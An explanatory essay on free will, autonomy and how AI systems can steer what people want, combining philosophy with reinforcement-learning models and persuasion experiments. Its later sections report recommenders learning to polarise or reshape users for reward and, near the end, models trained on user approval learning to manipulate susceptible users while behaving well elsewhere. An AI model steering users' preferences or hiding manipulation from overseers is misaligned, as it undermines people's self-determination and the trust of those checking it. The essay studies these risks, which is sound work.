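# Free will and self-determination when AI can steer what people want

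## What it means for a machine to choose what a person wants

Free will is the control over their choices that people need to be responsible for them. Western philosophers have argued about it since Plato and Aristotle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) recounts, and they mostly worried about large threats such as fate, a God who knows the future, and the laws of nature. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds a smaller, more immediate threat. Many people now use recommender systems (software that picks the next video, song or post) or conversational assistants every day, and these systems can affect what their users want. Preference steering means acting so that a person comes to want something in particular, whether or not the person notices. Parents, priests and advertisers have long done some of this, but an AI system could do it in private for years, using a detailed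 record of the person it is talking to.

Steering what people want is harder to judge than force or lying. A robber stops the victim from acting on their wants, and a liar misleads the victim about how to satisfy them, but neither changes the wants themselves. Both victims can complain afterwards that they did not get what they wanted. Someone whose wants have been changed cannot make that complaint if they get exactly what they now want.

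### Four things an influence can change

A preference is what a person wants or ranks above something else, including long-term goals and values. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preferences, which concern what the world ought to be like, from beliefs, which concern what it is like. They count automatic and unconscious likings as preferences, along with those a person could state on request.

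Suppose a city council wants a man called Karim to stop driving to work. It can change his options by closing the car park. It can change his beliefs by showing him that the bus is ten minutes faster, though he still wants a quick journey and will go back to the car if the timetable turns out to be wrong. Or it can change his preferences by giving him a free bus pass for a year, by the end of which he enjoys the ride and would take the bus even if it were slower. He may also form a preference about his own preferences, such as wanting to be someone who does not care about cars, so that it annoys him when he catches himself missing his old one.

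Philosophers call desires about one's own desires second-order desires. In Harry Frankfurt's standard example, an unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it. The idea is central to much of the later argument about autonomy. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies it to recommender systems, which rely on people's behaviour. Behaviour is poor evidence of what people want to want. Someone may watch a video to the end because they hate it, and wish never to see another like it. Franklin and colleagues point out that people also have preferences about how their preferences form. A woman might be glad that she loves opera and still object strongly if she learned that a hypnotist gave her the taste.

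In practice these four kinds of influence overlap. Karim's free pass changed his options first and his tastes only later. In Franklin and colleagues' account of preference change, the setting in which people choose, which behavioural scientists call choice architecture, shapes what they like, and people also come to like what they find themselves doing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that any design makes some actions easier and others harder, and that over time this can affect what people come to want. If that is right, any system that people use heavily changes their preferences at least a little. Steering is narrower than this background influence because it pushes people towards a particular want.

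Steering is not always wrong. *Constructive Alignment* lists kinds of deliberate shaping that many people accept, including moral education that trains desire by habit, as Aristotle proposed, and public health work on smoking. Steering is manipulation when it gets a person to choose or want something in a way that wrongs them as a chooser. People disagree about where manipulation begins, and a person's satisfaction afterwards does not settle whether they were manipulated. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which concerns an economy after artificial general intelligence, distinguishes satisfying a want that a system has induced from serving a commitment that the person endorses after well-informed reflection and can still revise. An AI delegate might faithfully follow someone's stated goal while narrowing their capacity to change it.

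### Determinism and free will

Philosophers had a more general worry about the origin of wants long before computers existed. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a man called Ted gets up during a football match to fetch a beer. If determinism is true, the state of the whole world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entailed that he would.

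Determinism is easy to confuse with fatalism and with predictability. Fatalism is the claim that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does, whereas in a deterministic world Ted's beer reaches his hand because he gets up for it. Predictability is different because a deterministic world could be far too complicated for anyone inside it to compute, and parts of an indeterministic world could be highly predictable. So an AI that forecast a person's choices very well would not show that determinism is true. Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether it is, and quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations.

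Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. In the classical version, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, a person is free when they do what they want and nothing stands in the way. Neither determinism nor steering prevents that, so a person whom a machine has steered with complete success is as free as anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) illustrates a problem with this version through the case of Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who does not know this, lets her choose between a blond Labrador puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. Classical compatibilists held that a person could have done otherwise if they would have done otherwise had they wanted to. Danielle passes that test because she would have taken the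 blond puppy if she had wanted it, even though she could not have wanted it. Most compatibilists now require more than unhindered action, for instance that the person can respond to reasons or identifies with the desire that moves them.

Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Its defenders argue for it in two main ways. One is that a free choice needs more than one possible future, and determinism leaves only one. The other is that a free person must be the ultimate source of what they do, but in a deterministic world, conditions sufficient for the act existed before the person was born. Peter van Inwagen's well-known version of the case is roughly that, if determinism is true, our present acts are consequences of the distant past and the laws of nature, and since neither of those is up to us, our acts are not up to us either. Incompatibilists need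 not believe that determinism is true. Those who do, and conclude that nobody has free will, are called hard determinists.

Libertarianism about free will, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that free will exists and requires determinism to be false. Some libertarians think a free choice needs no cause, some think the person's reasons cause it without making it inevitable, and others think the person causes it directly, in a way that can't be reduced to their reasons causing it. Critics of all three views reply that a choice looks like luck if nothing beforehand settles it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) adds impossibilism, the view that creatures like us could not have free will in any world, deterministic or not. Galen Strawson argues for it with a regress. People act as they do because of how they are, so to be responsible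 for an act they would have to have chosen how they are. They would also have to have made that choice for reasons, and chosen to be moved by those reasons, and so on without end.

None of these positions settles by itself what to think about steering, because steering could happen whether or not determinism is true. Even if determinism is false, an assistant might raise the chance that someone comes to want a thing from one in ten to nine in ten, and most people would still want to know whether that was all right. Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher and a libertarian about free will, discussed a similar case in 1788. He wrote that if some other being causes what a person wills, the willing is "the act and deed of that being", and that being deserves the credit or blame. It is much less clear whether this holds when the other being influences the person through conversation and true information.

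### Free will, autonomy and self-determination

Autonomy means governing oneself by one's own values and reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, calls it "a capacity for self-rule". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether people's desires are independent and authentic, from freedom, which concerns whether people can act on those desires. Most accounts of autonomy also require some competence, such as the ability to reason and to control oneself. Self-determination is the power of a person, or of a people, to decide their own future.

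Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* defines autonomy as the capacity for self-determination or self-governance, but writers on free will often use "self-determination" more narrowly to mean being the source of one's own act. Frankfurt's account of second-order desires began as a theory of free will and was then adopted by writers on autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. It is still useful to keep the three terms separate, because an AI could damage one of the things they name without damaging the other two.

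In *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook 2025), an AI that acts in humanity's best interests ends up holding the whole human race in a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot make them well. The same could happen to one man. Tomas is a retired teacher whose guardian is an AI system that works for his good. It decides where he lives, how he spends his money and which doctor he sees, and his wishes make no difference to the result. Tomas has lost self-determination, but his values have not changed. He still thinks a view of the sea is worth living in a cold house, and he can argue the point. When he insults his sister over lunch, he knows what he is doing and could have stayed quiet, so she is right to blame him. In the terms above, he keeps his autonomy and his free will.

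Suppose that a court gives Tomas back all his legal powers, but that during the guardianship the system gradually replaced his values with others, by means he would have rejected if he had known about them. He runs his own house and decides how his future goes. He can still keep quiet at lunch, and on many views he is still to blame when he doesn't. But he seems to have lost his autonomy. Suppose instead that he keeps his values and his legal powers but has a craving for cigarettes that he cannot resist. When he lights one, he lacks free will with respect to that act. The encyclopedia's entry on autonomy makes a similar point about addicted smokers, who can be autonomous people in general but helpless in this one activity.

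A person can have one of the three without the others because each concerns a different relation. Free will concerns Tomas's control over a particular choice, autonomy his relation to the values that guide his choices, and self-determination whether his decisions affect his later life. A people under colonial rule, for example, can lack self-determination even though every one of its members has free will. Some philosophers would dispute part of this. They think that nobody who lives under another's command is autonomous, however sound their values and however they came to be under that command, so they would say that Tomas lost his autonomy on the day the guardian took over. One loss may also lead to another. Krook expects that people who hand over their decisions will gradually lose the skill of making them, and a man who has decided nothing for ten years may have little competence left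 to govern himself.

### Ana and her assistant

Ana, a nurse, has talked with an AI assistant most days for two years about her shifts, her money and her friends. At the start she had no thought of leaving, but now she wants to give up nursing for a job in another city. She has had a month to think it over, she can give her reasons, and she is glad she wants this. She could stay at the hospital, and the new employer would hire her. She could have come to want this in four ways.

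In "open advice", Ana asks about her work and prospects. The assistant aims at no particular result and gives her the relevant true information, whichever choice it supports. It tells her about the better pay in the other city, and also about the rents there and her own hospital's plan to hire more staff.

In "selective advice", the assistant again says only true things, but it picks them to produce the want. It often mentions the pay but never the rents or the hiring plan.

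The assistant in "pressure" also aims to get Ana to move, and it relies on timing. It brings up the other city after night shifts and on weekends when she has seen nobody, because she resists less when she is tired or lonely. It can do this without saying anything false or leaving anything out.

In "upbringing" the assistant behaves just as it does in open advice, but an AI tutor taught Ana from early childhood and deliberately formed her values, including a love of new places and a low regard for staying put. The tutor had no particular job or city in mind. When Ana learns the facts about this job at thirty, they appeal to values the tutor gave her. In the other three versions she has the same values, but she got them from her family, her school and her work.

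Ana has the same options in every case. Open advice changes her beliefs, and her new want follows from them. Selective advice also changes her beliefs, but does so in order to produce the want. Pressure changes what she wants more directly, through her mood. In the upbringing case, the tutor had already shaped the standards by which she judges her own wants.

The four Anas are designed to be very nearly the same person by the time they decide. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* divides theories of free will by whether a person's past matters. Internalists think that only a person's psychology at the moment of action matters. Externalists think that history matters too, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. An internalist can still point to one difference, which is that the Ana who received selective advice does not know about the rents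 or the hiring plan. Any other difference must lie in the two years of conversation or in the childhood before them.

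## How an AI comes to steer preferences without being told to

In two of Ana's cases, selective advice and pressure, the assistant aims to make her want to move. Its makers may have given it that aim, perhaps because an employer in the other city paid them. But a system can come to behave this way even if its makers rewarded it only for satisfying its users.

### Why changing the user can pay

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards whatever raises the total. Suppose a company trains a music app this way and rewards it whenever the listener is satisfied. The company expects the app to find songs that suit the listener's taste. But if this week's songs affect what the listener likes next week, the app can also raise its total by playing songs that make the listener easier to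 please. Training reinforces whatever tends to come before high reward, so the app can learn either strategy without any concept of taste or persuasion.

This works only if the app's choices affect the listener's preferences, the reward comes from the changed preferences, and training looks far enough ahead to connect the later reward with the earlier songs.

### Rewards that the system can influence

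*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formulates the problem mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. This model consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

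The dynamic reward Markov decision process adds a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, and each action can change both the world and θ. The same step may therefore be worth 100 to a person in one frame of mind and −100 in another, and the system's actions help determine which frame of mind the person is in.

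Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now wants it never to show him any, even if he later becomes a believer, but if he did become one, he would want it always to show him more, even if he later lapsed.

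What the system does with Bob depends on whose evaluation counts at each step. One obvious rule is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at the time, which gives the total

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to it because they count each click as it happens. With real-time reward, the system gets −100 for the first conspiracy theory it shows Bob and +100 for each later one. If it plans three or more steps ahead, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

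Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence on someone by comparison with how the person's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing. They prove a result for simple cases in which the person has two possible reward functions, the outcome of each action is certain, and a change from one reward function to the other is permanent. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward has an incentive to cause the change once it plans far enough ahead. Over a long enough future, the higher average outweighs any reward lost at first.

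Shortening a system's planning horizon rules out slow kinds of influence and leaves less time for other kinds to work, but it can also keep the system from accounting for later harms. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less later on, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

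### Thirty days with two items

An invented example with smaller numbers shows why it is hard to say whether the user has gained. Item A gives her 0.6 units of satisfaction a day. Item B gives her only 0.3 a day for ten days, but by then she has come to like it, and it gives her 0.9 a day from then on. Over 30 days, A yields 18 units and B yields 21 (3 in the first ten days and 18 in the next twenty). A system that maximises the 30-day total will give her B from the first day, steering her preferences in the process. B's total doesn't catch up with A's until day 20, when both reach 12, so a system that planned only two weeks ahead would have given her A.

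The total of 21 mixes two standards because it uses her old preferences for the first ten days and her new ones for the rest. We can also score the whole month by either standard. B is worth 0.3 a day by her old preferences and 0.9 a day by her new ones. A now bores her, so by her new preferences it is worth only 0.2 a day.

| Preferences used to score the month | A every day | B every day |
|---|---|---|
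| Those she has on each day | 18 | 21 |
| Her first preferences throughout | 18 | 9 |
| Her later preferences throughout | 6 | 27 |

The system has left her with half the satisfaction she could have had if we measure it by her first preferences, but more than four times as much if we measure it by her later ones.

The gap between 27 and 6 is wider than the gap between 18 and 9, but that is a reason to side with the later preferences only if a unit of satisfaction is worth the same before and after the change. Nothing in the numbers supports that assumption. Averaging does not settle the choice either, because the result depends on a weight that the scores cannot supply. If her first preferences get a weight of w and her later ones get the remainder, A scores 6 + 12w and B scores 27 − 18w, so A comes out ahead when w is above 0.7 and B when it is below.

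Most people would choose the weight by asking what A and B are. If B is chamber music, they will probably trust the later preferences, and if B is a gambling game, the earlier ones, even though the numbers could be identical. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that in Bob's case, a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look welcome. A single reward function that treats the user's preferences as one more fact about the world doesn't solve the problem, because whoever writes it still has to decide how much the old and new preferences count.

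### Eight ways of choosing whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence people would object to or rules out too much. An AI that maximizes real-time reward converts Bob. Scoring everything by the preferences a person ends up with is even more permissive, because it ignores the person's earlier objections. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity between this objective and the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, where people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can score well by flattering the rater or hiding something.

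Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences looks safer and selects A in the 30-day example, but a system that does this may work against people changing their minds for good reasons. If Bob were a believer at the start, it would pull him back each time he began to doubt. It can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and he hates the life. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only his initial preferences.

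Three of the other proposals try to limit the system's influence. The first is to use the preferences the person would have developed without the system, and the second is to maximise real-time reward only in ways that leave that development undisturbed. Neither would let the system help people improve on the course they were already on. The third is to consider only the present step, which again results in clickbait. Another proposal is to treat one set of preferences as correct, such as those the person would have with full information, but someone would have to know which set that is.

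The last proposal, a form of unanimity, lets the system act only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. If the woman in the 30-day example would have had A anyway, this rule forbids giving her B, because her first preferences score B at 9 and A at 18. In Bob's case, it permits only leaving him alone. *Constructive Alignment* objects that such a cautious rule would often recommend inaction in real life, and Carroll and colleagues largely concede this.

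### Preference change and preference manipulation

None of these scores reflects how the woman came to like B. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and preference manipulation. Preference change is ordinary in itself, and whether it is permissible depends partly on the person's preferences about how their preferences form. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, they describe influence as manipulative if it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. They also cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who thinks hidden influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have the preference. On this view, learning and deliberately training one's own character are acceptable, but induced addiction is not.

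Two users could have the same 30 days and the same total of 21, but only one might have a complaint. The first user's app tells her that B is an acquired taste, and she decides to persevere. The second user's app plays B late at night, when she is too tired to skip it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent this difference, because its reward functions score what happens in the world and cannot score the change from one reward function to another.

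Franklin and colleagues' distinction supplies something the sums lack, but its weakness is that preferences about how one's preferences form can also change. Someone who has used a persuasive app for years may no longer mind being persuaded, and it is unclear whether her present tolerance or her earlier objection should count. Franklin and colleagues leave the exact line between acceptable and abusive change to future research.

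### Side effect, learned strategy and operator's aim

An AI system can change what someone wants in three different ways. To help tell them apart, we can ask whether the system would still give the woman B if her tastes were fixed, so that B would satisfy her 0.3 a day forever.

If the system would still choose B when B could not change the user's preferences, her new liking for B is a side effect. The system may have chosen B because it was the only item in stock. If the system would switch to A, the steering is a learned strategy, because B earns more reward only by changing her preferences. This happens in the 30-day example, whether or not anyone at the company thought of it. In the remaining case, the operator intends the change. The supplier of B pays the company for every user who comes to prefer it, and the company includes those payments in the reward.

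Evans and Kasirzadeh gave an early demonstration of the learned strategy in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). They trained a recommender on simulated users with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that later ones in the same direction would succeed more reliably. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes an online shop whose recommender learns, without anyone intending it, to shift customers' preferences to increase sales at the customers' expense. The paper contrasts this with research in which people set out to manipulate users.

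*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a model to show how an assistant that tries to be faithful to its user's values could change them as a side effect. The assistant estimates her values from the past, and the estimate follows her values at a rate λ. Because she relies on the assistant, her values move towards its estimate at a rate α. They also move towards what her changing circumstances call for at a rate w. If circumstances drift steadily, her values end up behind them by (α + λ)/(λw) times the drift per time step. With the default settings from the paper's simulations (0.1 for α and λ, 0.05 for w), her values lag by 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's influence. Updating the estimate five times as fast would reduce the lag to 24 steps.

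The distance between the user and the assistant's estimate of her does not depend on α, so the assistant seems to fit her equally well however strongly it holds her back, and she has no reason to use it less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Their model shows that steering can consist of keeping someone's preferences where they are. However, they assume that the assistant pulls people towards their past values, so the model is not evidence that real assistants do.

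Who is to blame and what might help depend partly on whether the steering comes from an operator's aim, a learned strategy or a side effect. Removing a payment from the reward deals with an operator's aim but leaves a learned strategy in place. Knowing the cause does not settle whether the user was manipulated. A language tutor's learned strategy might be to make pupils enjoy grammar, and few pupils would object if it did so openly. But a side effect could work through tiredness or compulsion and bypass reflection completely.

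### The argument that serving intent erodes agency

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) makes the much stronger claim that AI systems aligned to human intent, which do what people want or would approve of, will erode human agency "by design rather than accident". The paper defines agency as the ability to choose among several valuable goals and achieve them, now and in the future. This is closer to self-determination than to free will or autonomy.

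They start from two causal diagrams. In the first, which they attribute to standard safety research, human evaluation guides the AI and nothing acts on the evaluation. This diagram is acyclic, meaning no path of causes leads back to where it began. In the second, the AI acts on human evaluation, as do social and biological forces. This creates a cycle in which the AI's actions change what people approve of, and their approval shapes what the AI does next.

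Mitelut and colleagues define an intent-aligned system as one that picks the action it expects people to evaluate most highly, given their intent. They argue that losing options lowers that evaluation only if people notice the loss, and the effects of a very capable system may be too complicated to notice. Feeling in control doesn't protect people, because psychologists have found that people can feel in control when they are not. Mitelut and colleagues add that people with few, predictable goals are easier to satisfy than people with many complex ones. They conclude that optimisation will tend to make people's goals fewer and more predictable, and that people will approve of each step.

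Simulations support this. In them, a person chooses repeatedly among four options with the same average payoff. When the value of each option to the person drifts at random, all four remain in use after 10,000 steps. The simulations then add an AI that recommends whichever option it currently rates highest and slightly raises that option's value to the person. Each nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influence, yet the person ends up choosing a single option and collects more reward than before. An AI that knows only the person's starting values still does some damage, but less.

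The nudge matters more than its size suggests. Ten thousand random steps of size 1, up or down, typically end about 100 from the start, because most of them cancel out. Ten thousand nudges of 1/200 in one direction add up to 50. The result is a fair warning about weak but constant influences. But Mitelut and colleagues built the nudge into the simulation, and the AI did not discover that changing the person's values would be useful. By the test above, they have demonstrated a side effect, and their claim that such systems converge on changing people's values as a strategy needs other support.

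Some of that support comes from Carroll and colleagues, whose results show that a system can gain by changing its user. But their theorem applies only when the changed person yields more reward in the long run, and it does not imply that this person will have fewer goals. A music app with a large catalogue might do best with a listener who enjoys everything, because she is easy to please, in which case it would gain by broadening her taste. The second causal diagram shows that the AI can affect human evaluation, as any good teacher can, but it also leaves the direction of that effect open.

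The first diagram is also a little unfair to standard approaches. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that these approaches implicitly place human intent outside the physical world, as mind–body dualists do, but researchers who leave the causes of intent out of a model may only be simplifying. This is still a serious flaw when the system can act on those causes, and one can say so without accusing the researchers of dualism.

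Another objection is that most people want to keep some choices open and would be angry to learn that a machine had narrowed them, so a system that served their intent would count the narrowing as a loss. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this and answer that a system which weighs agency against its other goals will trade it away, and that people cannot object to losses they do not see, so the system's objective needs to protect agency separately. This is a good reason to distrust approval as a measure of intent. It is a weaker argument against serving intent, since a system that exploits what people fail to notice is not doing what they wanted. Much then depends on how approval and intent differ in practice, and on whether a given product earns more from narrow tastes or wide ones.

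## How far present systems change what people want

The models in the last section show that an AI system can gain by changing its user, but not whether the systems now in use change real people. Researchers have studied this by measuring people's beliefs, stated preferences, choices and values. The evidence is strong for beliefs and gets weaker with each step towards lasting values.

People also change without AI. A man who talks to an assistant every day for a year and then wants to leave the city might have wanted to leave anyway, or his sister might have talked him into it. So each result needs a comparison group, and what the result shows depends heavily on what that group did instead.

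### Beliefs and political opinions

By far the largest experiments are about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points relative to the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

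A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained, so a ten-point shift would shrink to about four points.

A scale from 0 to 100 does not separate what people believe a policy would do from what they want, but the models' methods suggest that they mostly changed beliefs. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Many of the participants were therefore probably like Karim when the council told him the bus was faster, and would change their minds back if the facts turned out to be wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information,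 fact-checking rated only 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Comparing people who talk to an AI with people who have no conversation can show that AI changes minds, but people already encounter plenty of human persuasion, so studies also compare AI with human persuaders. Bengio and colleagues conclude that in experiments AI systems are often at least as persuasive as people who are not experts. In one study of 1,242 people answering trivia questions, AI systems shifted beliefs about the right answer by 17 percentage points and human persuaders by 9. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) extends the comparison to professional canvassers, who moved opinions by 6.9 points, and finds that AI moved them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

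In most of these experiments, people could see that the AI was arguing for something. Bengio and colleagues also list an experiment on writing assistance that is closer to Ana's case of selective advice. Its 1,506 participants wrote about social media while a biased model suggested text. Their own views moved 13 points in the model's direction, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias.

AI persuasion is not necessarily bad for people. In another study, three rounds of conversation with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points among 2,190 people, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many of those people would presumably be glad of the change.

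### Stated preferences

In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. They then had a five-minute text conversation with a partner whom the researchers picked largely at random. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

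The counts that Shi and colleagues give for each group suggest that five minutes with an AI did little to make people want more of it. Before the conversation, about 68% of the people who went on to talk to an AI had already chosen one, as had about 62% of those who went on to talk to a person. The AI conversation raised the share choosing AI by only two or three points, while the human conversation lowered it by about 17. (These changes are approximate, because the earlier question was about the upcoming conversation and the later one about future experiences.) Most of the resulting gap between the groups seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found it less uncomfortable than they had feared. They rated their human partners as much less judgemental than they had expected.

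Shi and colleagues also report a longer trial, run with OpenAI, which gives the best available evidence on how preferences change over several weeks. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose to talk to a human. Among all 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The changes depended heavily on the topic.

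| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Willingness to choose an AI rose by about 13 points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, the content of the conversations probably caused the difference. However, every group used ChatGPT, so the trial did not compare a month with an assistant to a month without one. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained, and those who disliked the daily conversations may have been more likely to drop out. The researchers also asked people whom they would choose, but did not track whom they actually turned to.

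Even if the shift is real, it may not be steering. The study design included no instruction for ChatGPT to make people prefer it. In the two shorter experiments, people rated an AI's emotional support more highly after trying it, so some of them may have learned that it was better than they had thought. But participants whose ChatGPT more often validated their feelings or expressed affection were also more likely to choose an AI at the end, so its sympathy may have influenced their choice. This is only a correlation, and people who were already warming to ChatGPT may have confided in it more and received more sympathy in return. If the sympathy did cause the change, a company that wanted people to use its AI more would have a reason to train it to be more sympathetic.

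### Choices

People can report a new opinion without acting on it, so some researchers have measured what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants who talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than a control group. The strategies that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that produced signatures, and the effects on opinions and on signing were uncorrelated. Experiments on opinions are therefore not a safe basis for predicting how people will act.

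Decisions that involve money are a slightly harder test of AI influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes an experiment in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and a professional canvassing firm each tried to get people to give to charity. The AI's advantage over the professionals extended to real donations. Bengio and colleagues list a smaller study of 108 people in which an AI system tried to make them commit errors in a realistic task. Their error rate rose by 40 percentage points, although they had money at stake.

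A person may sign a petition or make one donation without any lasting change in what they want, and an assistant can also change what someone does without changing their preferences. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants that override a user's current request based on what they learned about the user in earlier conversations. In an experiment with 360 people, some participants asked for a letter cancelling something and received one suspending it instead. Of these, 75% sent the letter, and 11 of the senders still gave cancellation as their final intention. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent matched their requests. The 11 people kept their preference but lost some control over what happened, which is closer to a loss of self-determination than to preference steering.

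### Values

Values are harder to change and measure than opinions about a single policy. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 adults in the United States three successive dilemmas. For each, participants wrote advice to the person facing the dilemma, then completed a standard questionnaire about their own values. Before writing advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants could discuss it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed these models to help people think without recommending anything, and named no values in the instructions. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written text about the same dilemma.

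After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal interests, especially their own success and advancement, and relatively less to their ties with others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale compared with people who had only read the text, or about a third to a half of a standard deviation. The difference had almost disappeared after the third dilemma, which everyone considered without an AI.

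All three models appear to have influenced people in nearly the same direction, though nobody had asked them to. People's opinions of the model did not predict how far they moved, so distrusting a model they disliked would not easily have helped them notice its influence. But the conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time spent thinking about the dilemma may account for some of the effect. The comparison group also read something by an AI, so the experiment measures what conversation adds to reading and provides little evidence about the effect of AI compared with no AI.

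The effect can last longer when a chatbot has instructions to change people's views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to other subjects. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who came back. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people had given any ratings low enough to be argued upward. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed.

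The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, downwards from high ratings and upwards from low ones. The ratings might have shifted that way without any argument, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them a second time. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule this out. Their title still overstates the result, because participants rated the same acts again, and someone who now rates promoting a relative as a 7 instead of a 7.5 may have exactly the same values as before. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed little and inconsistently.

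A chatbot instructed to persuade has changed people's particular moral judgements for two weeks, and chatbots without such instructions have changed people's general priorities for a few minutes. I know of no experiment that has changed what someone wants from their life, or that has followed people long enough to find out whether this happens.

### Ordinary conversations and the approval of users

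Experiments on people who have agreed to take part show what AI can do to them, but not how often this happens in normal use or whether training encourages it. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those who were susceptible. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify them and behave well with everyone else. Extra safety training sometimes helped and sometimes made the manipulation subtler. Because the simulated users were language models, the experiment did not establish whether real people approve of such treatment.

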